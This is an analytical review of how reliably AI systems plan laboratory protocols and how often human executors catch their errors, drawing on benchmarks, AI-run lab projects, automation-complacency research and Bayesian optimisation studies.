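The chance of an error depends heavily on what the scientist asks the AI to plan. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) tested an easy case, in which an AI agent turns a plain-language request into instructions for an automated laboratory. In a simulated laboratory that mixed coloured liquids, the agent produced a correct protocol on the first attempt in 63 of 65 trials (97%). It chose from a fixed menu of tasks and devices, and software checked its work for invalid settings. In one of the two failures, it skipped fetching a beaker before mixing the colours, which anyone carrying out the plan would have noticed.

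Other errors would have been much harder to notice. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that the agent's main source of errors was making assumptions when it should have asked the scientist. In one case, it assumed that a balance didn't need zeroing before use. In another, it planned a series of crystallization experiments to maximise only the yield, although the original procedure also aimed for purity. When it had a tool for asking questions, it asked about the aims, which the request hadn't specified.

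A scientist following an AI's plan can check what it contains, but its assumptions are often unstated. If the plan never mentions zeroing the balance, for example, nothing in it shows her that there was a decision to make. She would have to think of the question herself, and the more complete the plan looks, the less reason she has to do so.

Results are very different on harder tasks. *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) tested current AI systems on molecular cloning, a routine way of assembling pieces of DNA. In 50 tasks taken from real laboratory notebooks, the AI had to write a complete protocol for making a specified product, and a simulator then ran the protocol. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 27.0% of attempts, and the other seven in 4.0% to 19.0%. Astra's overall score, which also includes 15 design tasks, was 30.6%.

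Most of these plans were therefore wrong, but many were sound apart from a few bad decisions. For example, the systems often chose pairs of primers (short pieces of DNA) that matched the correct sequence but couldn't work together in the same reaction. Sivakumar and colleagues write that a molecular biologist would ordinarily foresee and prevent several of the faults when designing the protocol.

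Preventing a mistake while designing a protocol is easier than noticing it in someone else's. A biologist who picks two primers herself has to think about whether they work together. If she is given a finished plan with two primers that are each correct but don't work together, she will notice the problem only if she compares them.

One of the design tasks was even worse for an executor. The systems submitted 39 sets of DNA constructs, of which 38 had the four main constructs right, and every step for building them worked as written. But none of the sets included a fifth construct, a control needed to rule out another explanation of the experiment's result. An executor could therefore carry out such a plan perfectly and get clean data, but be unable to interpret it.

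Errors like these fall into types. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LabCompiler*, planted four types of error in 2,000 biology protocols to test software that repairs them:

- a wrong value or material in place of the right one
- a missing step that a later step relies on
- two distant steps that contradict each other
- a vague phrase, such as "an appropriate amount", in place of a number

They also collected errors that student teams had made in protocols for a genetic engineering competition.

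Some types of error are probably easier to notice than others. Anyone who knows the usual value can spot a wrong one. A missing step is harder to notice because nothing in the text points to it, and a reader will catch a contradiction only if she remembers the earlier passage when she reaches the later one. Vague instructions are easy to notice, but the person running the experiment can easily fill in her own number without telling anyone. A careful technician can also follow a flawed protocol exactly, and Li and colleagues warn that software can turn one into valid code that faithfully carries out an invalid experiment.

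*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models adapt an existing protocol to a new purpose. Its 149 tasks were based on the differences between published protocols and versions that scientists had modified for their own experiments. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available credit, and the other eight models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. Even when graders counted only the best of ten attempts at each task, the strongest model missed about a quarter of the credit. Models did worse where an answer depended on knowing from practice which approach an expert would prefer.

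These percentages are shares of marks, so 59.2% doesn't mean that 41% of the plans would fail. Sivakumar and colleagues also chose difficult tasks and didn't let the models ask questions. No scientists took the test, so nobody knows how a person would have scored. Benchling, the company behind both benchmarks, says that human errors in cloning are frequent too, and often surface only after days or weeks of work.

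In the June 2025 version of Zhou and colleagues' safety benchmark, no model scored above 70% at identifying the hazards in a described laboratory scene. The models included GPT-4o and others that newer ones have since replaced, so the result is weak evidence of how many hazards a current system would miss.

The failure rate thus runs from about 3% for mixing colours to 73% for cloning with the best available system. This spread makes it hard for an executor to know how suspicious to be. Suppose a laboratory gets 95 routine plans a year, of which 1% are wrong, and 5 difficult plans, of which 70% are wrong. Only four or five of the 100 plans are wrong, so the AI seems quite reliable, but an executor who judges a difficult plan by that overall rate underestimates its chance of being wrong by a factor of about 16. She could correct for this if she knew which plans were difficult for the AI, but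 they may not be the ones that look difficult to her.

### What happens as errors become rare

A sensible executor should become less suspicious as the AI gets better. Signal detection theory says by how much. Let p be the share of steps that are wrong, before she has looked at any particular one. When a step looks odd, she can ask how many times more likely it is to look that odd if it is wrong than if it is right. Multiplying this ratio by p/(1 − p) gives the odds that the step is wrong. As with the earlier rule for stopping a doubtful step, an alarm is worthwhile when those odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranged, this means that the ratio has to exceed a threshold called β:

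β = ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The ratio (1 − p)/p rises from 9 when 10% of steps are wrong to 199 when 0.5% are. If the consequences of right and wrong calls stay the same, the best threshold, β, rises about 22-fold, so she should ignore many odd-looking steps that were worth checking at the higher error rate. The formula also works for whole protocols. Every BioLP-bench protocol contains a fatal error, so p is 1, β is zero, and the best response is always to say that something is wrong.

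Suppose an executor has a d′ of 2, and missing an error is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

| | 10% of steps wrong | 0.5% of steps wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Best threshold, β | 0.9 | 19.9 |
| Share of wrong steps she flags | 85% | 31% |
| Share of right steps she flags | 17% | 0.6% |
| Errors she misses per 1,000 steps | 15 | 3 |

With the better AI, she goes from catching most errors to missing most of them, even though her ability is the same in both columns and she follows the formula exactly in both. If she kept her old threshold with the better AI, she would raise about 170 false alarms per 1,000 steps to catch four errors, and few laboratories would tolerate that for long.

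The better AI still leaves fewer errors in the finished work, 3 instead of 15. If the remaining errors are no worse than the old ones, everybody is better off. But the executor is now much less likely to catch any particular error.

More harmful misses can offset this. If missing an error were 220 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 10 times, β would be back at about 0.9 even with the better AI. So an executor should keep a low threshold for questioning any step that could burn or poison her, whatever the AI's record, and a higher one for steps that could only waste an afternoon. This advice assumes that she can recognise the dangerous steps, but the students averaged only 65.5% on the safety questions, so she may not always be able to.

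People miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools among other objects in simulated luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when only 1% did. In a larger set of experiments in 2007, Wolfe's group found that volunteers' sensitivity stayed the same when targets were rare but their criterion shifted, much as in the table above.

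Some of those misses may have happened because people were used to answering "no" and pressed the wrong key. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let people take back their last answer, and the effect mostly disappeared. Someone carrying out a protocol can usually go back to an earlier line too. But when Wolfe's group repeated the test in 2009 with harder, more realistic luggage images, people often missed rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

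The volunteers in the luggage studies were looking at pictures and knew what a tool looks like. An error in an experimental plan has no standard appearance, so rare errors may be even easier to miss in a plan. But someone carrying out a protocol spends minutes or hours on a step, while someone searching an image gives up after a few seconds. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment with protocols, varying how often they contain an error and measuring how many scientists find it.

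The formula also assumes that the executor looks at every step. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, 1993) demonstrated a different problem, in which people stop looking. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions, and they had to step in whenever it missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

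People caught 82% of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when its reliability was steady. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. The rarity of failures can't fully explain it, because one of the steady systems missed more than two in five malfunctions. People seem to have come to trust a system that performed consistently, even when it performed poorly. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all of the failures with both kinds of system.

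A laboratory that has used the same AI planner for months resembles the steady condition, with bench work in place of the manual tasks. A scientist who reads the plan before starting is more like the people who only had gauges to watch. Reading the plan first should therefore help scientists notice errors, although a wrong amount in one line of a protocol is much harder to recognise than a gauge that drifts into the red.

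The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. The studies it covers come mostly from aviation and process control, so they can't show how quickly a chemist comes to trust an AI's plans, but they make it unlikely that chemists are immune to complacency.

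### When a check is worth the time

Missing errors because of rarity or habit is at least unintentional. An executor can also decide, quite reasonably, that checking isn't worth her time. A check pays for itself when

p × d × L > c

where p is now the chance that the plan contains a serious error, d is the chance that the check finds it, L is the loss if nobody does, and c is the cost of the check. (This d is a plain probability and has nothing to do with d′.) Suppose that 0.5% of plans are wrong, that a check finds 40% of errors, about the rate at which the students found them in BioLP-bench, and that a failed experiment wastes 40 hours. The check saves an average of 0.005 × 0.4 × 40 hours, or about 5 minutes. If it takes 30 minutes, she should skip it.

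With these numbers, a 30-minute check breaks even when about 3% of plans are wrong. Plans for difficult cloning projects are wrong far more often than that. If 73% of them fail, the check saves nearly 12 hours on average, so for now it is well worth doing for this kind of work, even if it is tedious.

The value of checking also depends heavily on whether the error rate is per step or per plan. If each step has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, a 20-step plan has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one. Checking it takes 30 minutes and saves about an hour and a half on average, so it is well worth doing. On these numbers, an executor could reasonably skip the check only if the AI got fewer than about one step in 600 wrong.

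Once an AI is that good, further improvement makes errors rarer and also makes the executor less likely to catch those that remain, because she raises her threshold for flagging a step. In the worked example above, the error rate fell 20-fold, but the share of steps that were both wrong and flagged fell about 55-fold, from 8.5% to 0.16%. Half an hour spent reading the plan therefore catches fewer errors as the AI improves, and a busy person will spend that time on something else.

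The check is worth more when an error would waste more time. If a wrong plan would waste 4,000 hours, the check saves an average of 8 hours per plan even when only 0.5% of plans are wrong. It is worthwhile unless fewer than one plan in 3,200 is wrong.

People other than the executor can lose these hours too. Suppose she follows an AI's plan to prepare a reference solution that her whole department uses to calibrate its instruments. The concentration is wrong, and a hundred people, including her, each lose 40 hours. The check was worth 5 minutes if she counts only her own lost time, but 8 hours if she counts the whole department's. She can therefore skip it without being lazy or misjudging the odds, and leave the department much worse off.

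Economists call harm that falls on someone other than the person deciding an externality. The usual remedies are to make that person bear more of the harm or to pay for the precaution directly. A laboratory could make checking part of the job and set aside time for it, so that a scientist carrying out a plan doesn't lose half an hour of her own work whenever she protects someone else's. It would also have to tell her which plans feed into other people's work, since she may see only her own instructions.

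All of this assumes that the scientist knows the error rate, and she usually has to guess it from experience. The technician described earlier stopped recalculating dilutions after thirty correct plans in a row, but an AI that got 10% of its plans wrong would still produce such a run about 4% of the time. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.5%, the scientist would need to see about 600 correct plans in a row.

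Her record of the AI's errors also includes only the ones she notices. If she finds 40% of errors and the AI makes an error in 10% of its plans, there is a 29% chance that she will find none in thirty plans. Bad results don't reliably correct the impression that the AI is reliable, because they can also come from an executor's own mistakes, as when novices following AI-written protocols asked for the wrong reagents. Planted test errors would give her a better estimate of how many errors she misses. Without such a test, the AI will seem more reliable to her if she checks less, because she will find fewer errors.

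## Biologists carrying out protocols written by language models

Since 2025, several groups have had people do laboratory work that a language model planned. None set out to measure whether those people questioned the plans. The evidence comes from incidental details in the groups' reports, such as who could change a plan and what the laboratory did with a plan that made no sense.

### An odd instruction that was right

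In molecular cloning, scientists join pieces of DNA, then get bacteria to take up the joined DNA and copy it. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes the Red Queen Bio project, in which GPT-5 proposed changes to both stages. Scientists carried out its protocols and uploaded the results.

GPT-5 worked from fixed prompts, with no human input beyond clarifying questions, because OpenAI wanted to be sure that any new idea came from the model. A scientist who persuaded GPT-5 to drop a step would have spoiled the test, so the fact that the scientists ran the steps doesn't show that they trusted the AI. The scientists did postpone reactions that needed custom reagents the laboratory didn't have, but OpenAI mentions no other screening.

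Biologists generally consider the bacteria used in the second stage fragile and handle them gently. GPT-5 proposed spinning them down in a centrifuge and concentrating them before adding the DNA. An experienced biologist could reasonably have rejected this step, but it was the best of 13 changes GPT-5 proposed for this stage and raised efficiency more than 30-fold.

A scientist who refused the rough handling would have lost most of the gain, and she would probably have thought she had saved a batch of cells. The two stages together improved 79-fold, but the best change to the joining stage gave only a 2.6-fold improvement by itself. Looking the step up might have helped her, since other researchers had already reported concentrating the cells at an earlier point.

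GPT-5 changed the joining stage by adding two proteins that, as far as OpenAI knows, nobody had used together in a laboratory method. When the team tested each protein without the other, the reaction did worse than with the ordinary method. A cautious scientist might sensibly try two strange additions one at a time, and here she would have got a bad result both times and concluded that the AI was wrong.

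It made sense to run these steps without arguing because mistakes did little damage. A round took a day or two, several variants ran side by side, and OpenAI had chosen a harmless system. Suppose a biologist is 95% sure that the centrifuge will ruin the cells, that ruined cells waste an hour, and that a real improvement is worth 100 hours. By the rule for stopping a doubtful step, she should still run it, because the expected loss is 0.95 hours and the expected gain is 5 hours.

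This case doesn't show, though, that odd instructions are usually right. GPT-5 proposed 44 reactions for the joining stage, and the team at first measured each only once. When the team retested the best eight, many showed smaller effects than before. OpenAI naturally gives most space to the changes that worked.

Red Queen Bio and the company Robot on Rails also had a robot run one of the modified protocols. The protocol gave a 2.13-fold improvement over the ordinary method when the robot ran it and a 2.39-fold improvement when people did, although the robot's plates grew about a tenth as many colonies overall. The robot couldn't question the protocol, so the similar improvements suggest that the scientists mainly contributed manual skill in this case. OpenAI doesn't report what the scientists thought of the instructions or what their clarifying questions were. Those questions may be the closest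 thing to a record of their doubts.

### A negative volume of water

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes a larger project that OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks published in February 2026. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein without living cells. Robots did most of the handling, while Ginkgo's staff mainly prepared, loaded and unloaded materials. The laboratory ran 480 plates over six rounds, each plate with room for 78 different mixtures.

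Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* gives one of two accounts of what happened when GPT-5 specified something impossible. In this account, the team gave GPT-5 new ingredients, and it included so many that it set the amount of water to a negative number. Ginkgo's "robot technicians", presumably the people who run the robots, saw the problem and ran the experiments anyway at a slightly larger total volume.

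Smith and colleagues describe a plate on which GPT-5 tried to override the fixed amount of a buffer to make room for other ingredients, which took the total above the 20-microlitre limit. They don't mention negative water. This is probably the same plate, though neither source confirms it. But the paper lists it as one of two plates whose flaws the team found after running them.

The two accounts differ on whether anyone noticed the problem in time. If the magazine is right, technicians recognised an impossible instruction, blamed the plan and worked around it. If the paper is right, nobody noticed in time, and the larger volume was just what the machines dispensed. The paper is probably more reliable about the timing, since the people who ran the plates helped to write it. Neither source names anyone who decided to go ahead.

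The plate had also passed an automatic check. Before each run, software tested the design, including its layout, controls and permitted volumes. Smith and colleagues don't explain exactly how the faulty plate got through, but a negative volume of water could explain it. Each well held 20 microlitres and needed 2 of buffer, 2 of DNA and 5 of cell extract, which left 11 for everything else. If a design listed 12 microlitres of other ingredients and −1 of water, the total would still be 20 and would pass a check on the total, but no machine can dispense −1, so the well would end up with 21.

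Understating the amount of buffer would have the same effect, because a machine put 2 microlitres of it into every well regardless of what the design specified. The team later changed the software to catch the error.

Working around an impossible step also changes the experiment. With 21 microlitres in place of 20, every ingredient is about 5% more dilute than planned. This hardly matters for one plate in a search through thousands of mixtures, but if nobody records the change, the AI will plan its next experiment as if the result came from the original mixture.

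The second faulty plate was more obviously wrong. GPT-5 divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting units, so the only ingredients added to each well were two sugars, glucose and ribose, and the wells made no protein. A biochemist who read the design would almost certainly have noticed, but software turned the designs into instructions for the robots, so nobody had to read them first. At a minute per plate, someone could have glanced at all 480 in eight hours, though studying each of the 29,527 different mixtures for a minute would have taken about 490 hours.

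Smith and colleagues note that less than 1% of the plates they ran were flawed. The true share could be higher, because they count only the fundamental flaws they discovered. The team noticed the sugar plate because it produced nothing. A subtler mistake might only have lowered the yield, and the mixture would have looked unpromising. The figure also leaves out designs that the software rejected. The team had GPT-5 generate twice as many designs as needed because some failed the software's check.

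Angelopoulos and colleagues found a similar gap with their laboratory agent. Their software checked the settings in a plan but not the code the agent wrote, and the agent once wrote faulty code. They describe some of its protocols as "structurally valid but semantically imprecise". Automatic checks are still useful, but a technician who doesn't read a plan because it passed one risks an omission error, which is missing a problem because the software didn't flag it.

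### More notes than staff could use

GPT-5 also kept a laboratory notebook for the Ginkgo project, recording how it had analysed earlier results, why it had included or left out each ingredient, and what it planned to try next. Of the projects described here, this one comes closest to having an AI justify its experiments to the people running them.

Some of the notes were useful criticisms of the laboratory's work. In early entries, GPT-5 noted that repeated measurements of the same mixture varied by more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff responded by changing some of the stock solutions, and the typical variation within a plate fell to 17%.

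But GPT-5 wrote so many entries suggesting new ingredients that the team asked it to rank its suggestions. The staff then bought the ones that were commercially available. As at Red Queen Bio, the filter we know about was whether the laboratory could get the material. The team may also have had doubts about particular suggestions, but the paper doesn't describe any.

An AI's summary of its own reasons saves time but may leave out something important. GPT-5 left nicotinamide, a form of vitamin B3, off its ranked list but later used it in all of the best mixtures. Someone who relied on the list alone wouldn't have known that this ingredient would matter.

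In the first three rounds, the team also had a second language model grade the designs. It acted as a senior scientist and criticised each design and its justification. Some of the best mixtures came from designs it had scored low. In the next two rounds, the team picked at random among designs that had passed the software check, and the cost of making the protein kept falling.

Smith and colleagues couldn't establish whether high scores went with better designs, because GPT-5 also gained internet access and the staff improved the cell extract between rounds. Still, if a language model can't easily pick out good experiments from their written rationales, a technician skimming the same rationales may struggle too.

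### Novices who could choose what to follow

In both of these projects, staff ran designs the AI gave them. The nonprofit Active Site gave people more freedom in a randomized trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on five tasks, such as growing cells and assembling DNA. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025. They received no protocols and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

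The models did badly at planning the DNA assembly, often giving wrong sequences and reagents. People with AI requested their first materials sooner than people without it, but asked for the right materials at a similar rate. They apparently spent less time working out what they needed.

The totals don't establish that the novices accepted the AI's mistakes. Suppose both groups asked for the right materials 40% of the time, an invented figure. The AI group would get that result if the AI was right 40% of the time and everyone followed it, or if the AI was right only 20% of the time and people replaced a quarter of its wrong answers with right ones.

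Active Site recorded the chats as well as the requests, so it could probably find out which is closer to the truth by counting how often people asked for a reagent after the AI had wrongly recommended it. That would show how often people followed bad advice at a real bench, although these people were novices and had asked for the advice themselves.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer. This is plausible, but the trial included no experts for comparison. The team found no clear sign that participants with more biology experience benefited differently from AI when growing cells, but this is weak evidence because 84% of all participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of experience.

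The novices who had AI did become more sceptical of it in general. Between the second and eighth weeks, they came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. In the flight simulator, by contrast, people grew complacent about a steady system within 20 minutes. One likely reason for the difference is that failures were easier to see in the laboratory, where participants could have their assembled DNA sequenced and get the result within a day.

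However, people can lose confidence in an AI without knowing which of its instructions is wrong. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that 16% of the AI group eventually assembled the DNA, compared with 18% of the others. For growing cells, where the models gave people usable step-by-step instructions, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. Either difference could be due to chance, but the results are consistent with people getting further when the instructions were good and being unable to do much when they were bad. The models in the study are now more than a year old, and newer ones probably give a different mix of good and bad instructions.

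### Ignoring good advice

People can also reject correct advice, which researchers call *under-reliance* (*over-reliance* is accepting wrong advice). In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems to 57 novices working at a computer. Language models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, but the models often did better alone. On a test of molecular biology techniques, models alone scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%.

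If the novices had copied the models' answers, they would have scored about as well as the models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that novices relying too little on the models may explain part of the gap, and report that people who deferred more to the AI tended to do better. But the researchers didn't measure how often anyone rejected a correct answer.

There is reason to doubt that under-reliance explains most of the gap. Suppose the novices received answers as good as the ones the models gave alone, which were right 49% of the time. To score only 25%, they must have discarded about half of the right answers, even if every point they earned came from the AI. Yet Zhang and colleagues describe them as showing "a high degree of deference". The low score and the deference are easier to reconcile if the novices were getting worse answers. They wrote their own prompts and chose among several models,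 whereas the team gave the models each question in full when testing them alone.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 83.1% of participants with AI tried to verify its output. That figure covers anyone who tried at least once, and the team used a language model to sort participants' notes into such categories. The count probably includes some people more than once, because no share of 57 or fewer people comes to 83.1%, while 64 out of 77 does.

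The checking didn't make people good judges of their own answers. When participants said they were 100% confident, those with AI scored about 45% on average and those without it scored about 35%.

On one test, however, novices with AI outscored the best model alone, 27.8% to 21.1%. The test was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. The novices may have improved on the AI's answers, but a few participants also found some of the questions posted online.

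These were desk problems, so they can't show how people treat an instruction to pick up a tube.

### Deciding what reaches the bench

Scientists have more say in some better-known systems, such as Co-Scientist, where experts chose which ideas to test. With Robin, the AI proposed the experiments, people carried them out, and the AI analysed the data. CRISPR-GPT, a language-model assistant for planning gene-editing experiments, has guided junior researchers new to gene editing through real experiments.

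A scientist who can choose among an AI's suggestions can reject one without openly refusing it, by leaving it off the list. This is probably the easiest way to reject an AI's idea, because nobody has put time or money into it yet and nobody has to be told they are wrong. It is also hard to study. Reports of successful treatments or experiments usually leave out the dropped suggestions, so we can't judge from published successes how critical the scientists were.

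Some scientists go further and keep AI out of the experiment altogether. Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Desk*, interviewed 12 hands-on researchers in fields such as neuroscience, biochemistry and nuclear fusion. Six used AI to brainstorm experimental protocols, and two used it to verify their own calculations. For most interviewees, AI played little part in the physical work.

The reason they gave most often was the consequences of a mistake. A neuroscientist said that one error during surgery on a rat could waste ten hours in the operating room and months of training the animal. He weighed the time AI might save him against the time he would lose if it was wrong, much as someone would when deciding whether a check is worthwhile. A fusion researcher worried that ChatGPT sounded completely certain even when it was wrong.

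A biochemist was willing to let AI draft small parts of a protocol but not a whole experiment. She moves between rooms as she works, and the AI has no information about where things are or how long each stage takes in her laboratory. This kind of doubt is useful because it draws on her knowledge of those facts. A technician who knows little about the chemistry might still notice that a plan requires her to be in two rooms at the same time.

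The interviews also revealed a practical obstacle to questioning a plan halfway through. Some of these laboratories ban phones and laptops to prevent contamination or electrical interference. The biochemist wears gloves that may have reagents or cells on them, and carries her protocol on a laminated sheet that she can wipe down. If she doubts a step, she can't easily look it up or ask the AI to explain it. She has to either carry on or stop to check, perhaps leaving cells unattended.

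Hou and colleagues asked the participants to imagine better tools. Most wanted an assistant that would stay quiet until they asked it something, though several wanted it to interrupt when they were about to make a serious mistake. The biochemist imagined screens at every workstation that would show her the next step and any problems her colleagues had run into with that step. The warnings might help her catch a bad step, but a screen that always shows the next step could also get her used to following it, especially if the same AI wrote the protocol.

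These are opinions from 12 people, most of them early in their careers and probably more open to AI than average. The team didn't watch them work, and the interviews weren't about carrying out a complete AI-written plan. The participants could also decide how much to use AI, whereas a technician whose employer hands her an AI-generated plan may share their doubts but have much less choice.

### The missing experiment

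The most direct test of whether scientists question AI-generated plans would be to plant errors in some plans, give them to scientists to carry out, and count how many object. Nobody seems to have published such a study. Brief searches of a preprint server and of PubMed, a database of medical research, found none, but may have missed one.

Researchers have planted errors in protocols, but mainly to test readers who knew there was a mistake to find or, as Li and colleagues did, to test software that repairs protocols. Such software would spare laboratory staff some bad steps, but because they would see fewer of the AI's mistakes, they might trust its plans too much.

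Active Site's trial has the opposite limitation. People carried out what the AI suggested, and its errors were real rather than planted, so nobody knows in advance where they are. Red Queen Bio's scientists carried out complete AI-written protocols, but under rules that left them almost no room to object. As a result, nobody has measured how often working scientists stop a faulty step in an AI-generated plan, or how often they stop a good one.

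## Chemists and materials scientists working from algorithmic suggestions

Chemists took suggestions from algorithms for years before language models could write protocols. A common method is Bayesian optimisation, a statistical procedure for finding good experimental conditions in as few runs as possible. It suggests, for example, a temperature and a few amounts, and the chemist already knows how to do the rest. The suggestions often look odd and come without reasons, so chemists' reactions to them are a useful comparison for reactions to an AI that explains its plans.

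### How Bayesian optimisation chooses an experiment

Take a chemist who wants to raise the yield of a reaction. The method has four steps:

1. She runs a few experiments under varied or random conditions.
2. Software fits a statistical model to the results. For any untried conditions, the model gives a predicted yield and an uncertainty, which is small close to conditions she has tried and large far away from them.
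3. The software scores the untried conditions and proposes the ones with the highest score.
4. She runs that experiment, the software updates the model with the result, and they go back to step 3.

A common score is the *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a new run should beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero. Savage and del Rio Chanona (2024), in *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems*, give the formula, which in simpler notation is

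EI = (μ − b) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), with z = (μ − b)/σ

Here μ is the predicted yield, σ is its uncertainty and b is the best yield so far. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z. A higher prediction or a larger uncertainty raises the score.

Suppose the best yield so far is 70%. Conditions A are close to ones that worked, and the model predicts a yield of 71%, give or take 1 point. Conditions B are unlike anything the chemist has tried, and the model predicts 60%, give or take 15 points. A has an 84% chance of beating the record, compared with 25% for B, but B could beat it by far more than the point or two possible with A. The expected improvement is 1.1 points for A and 2.3 for B, so the software proposes B.

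The chemist therefore gets a suggestion with a predicted result 10 points worse than her current one. Even if the model is exactly right, the suggestion will fail to improve on her current result three times out of four.

Other suggestions look foolish because the method has no built-in knowledge of chemistry. *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* (Cissé, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot at the University of Liverpool that used Bayesian optimisation to look for mixtures that produce hydrogen under light. Three of the ten possible ingredients were dyes, and all three made the mixture worse. The algorithm stopped adding them after a few batches, but it had to learn about each one separately because it did not represent dyes as a category. With 100 dyes, it would still have evaluated them one by one.

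A scientist at the bench can't tell whether an algorithm's odd suggestion comes from deliberate exploration or from ignorance, because either way she gets a row of numbers. If she could tell, she could run the exploratory experiments and skip the others. According to *The Chemical Imitation Game*, an experienced medicinal chemist asks whether she can make a molecule affordably and whether its mechanism is plausible. A row of numbers doesn't help her answer these questions, and her own sense of what is odd can mislead her, as the centrifuge step in the cloning project showed.

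LabMate.ML, a free program for laboratories that can't afford robots, starts with no knowledge, so its first suggestions are random conditions, which a chemist tests by hand. Chemistry World's *Machine-learning software competes with human experts to optimise organic reactions* reports that the program often does as well as expert chemists, which somewhat surprised its developers.

### Losing trust after bad suggestions

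In a 2022 talk, *Bayesian Optimization in Biochemistry*, Peter Frazier drew on three design projects in which laboratory scientists tested an algorithm's recommendations. He warned that recommended molecules that perform poorly "can destroy trust", and that experimentalists can have unrealistic expectations. He also noted that the data used to train these algorithms often lack negative examples, which probably makes early suggestions worse, since a model trained on few failures can't easily predict one. These observations come from his experience working on such methods, not from measurements.

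Chemists could lose trust in a useful algorithm and give up on it because of bad luck. If each suggestion has a 25% chance of beating the record, like conditions B above, and the attempts are independent, 24% of chemists will see their first five suggestions fail. Those chemists can't tell from the failures alone whether they were unlucky or the algorithm is bad.

Psychologists call this reluctance *algorithm aversion*. In the 2015 paper that introduced the term, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a person's. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the person.

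Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore described the opposite, *algorithm appreciation*, in 2019. Laypeople gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, which made their estimates less accurate.

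Aversion is therefore more likely when people have seen the algorithm fail, know the subject well, and are comparing its answer with their own. A chemist using Bayesian optimisation is in that position, since each failed suggestion shows up as a poor yield that can be traced to the algorithm. A technician who receives a finished protocol may be closer to Logg's laypeople, because she may have no answer of her own to compare it with and a wrong step doesn't always cause a visible failure. Neither psychological study tested chemists, so this is a guess about how the findings apply to lab work.

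Chemists have judged computer-planned synthesis routes, the sequences of reactions that lead to a target molecule, in blind tests. Marwin Segler, Mike Preuss and Mark Waller reported in 2018 that organic chemists, on average, rated their program's routes as equivalent to published ones. In 2020, Barbara Mikulak-Klucznik and colleagues found that experts mostly couldn't tell a program's routes to complex natural products from routes designed by people.

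These tests measured the quality of the routes. A chemist in an ordinary laboratory knows that a computer planned the route, and might judge it more or less harshly for that reason. Showing chemists the same routes with and without a label identifying them as computer-planned would separate this effect from that of route quality. If chemists rated a route lower only when they knew its origin, better planning software wouldn't correct the lower rating.

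### Choosing from the algorithm's list

Chemists may accept an algorithm more readily if they have some say in what it does. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in a 2018 study that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The simplest way to give chemists a say is to have the algorithm offer several suggestions and let them choose.

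In *Intuition-Enabled Machine Learning Beats the Competition*, Duros, Grizou and colleagues (2019) experimented with a large wheel-shaped molybdenum compound that crystallizes only under some conditions. In each of ten rounds, an algorithm suggested 20 experiments, a chemist picked 10, and an automated platform ran those. For comparison, chemists and the algorithm also each chose 100 experiments without the other.

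The team then trained a model on the data from each run and tested how often it correctly predicted whether crystals would form.

| Who chose the experiments | Runs | Accuracy of the resulting model |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (starting data only) | | 66.5% |
| Chemists alone | 2 | 66.3% |
| Algorithm alone | 2 | 71.8% |
| Chemists choosing from the algorithm's list | 3 | 75.6% |

The figures measure how informative each set of experiments was, not how well the chemists or the algorithm could predict crystals. The test used 989 experiments, so the 3.8-point difference between the teams and the algorithm is about 38 correct predictions.

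With two or three runs each, one person's habits can shift an average a lot. Of the two chemists who worked alone, one explored about as widely as the algorithm, and the other did little better than a random search. The group's earlier study, *Human versus Robots in the Discovery and Crystallization of Gigantic Polyoxometalates* (2017), also found large differences between two chemists. There, the chemists' data did help, giving 77.1% accuracy, against 82.4% for the algorithm and 68.1% for a random search.

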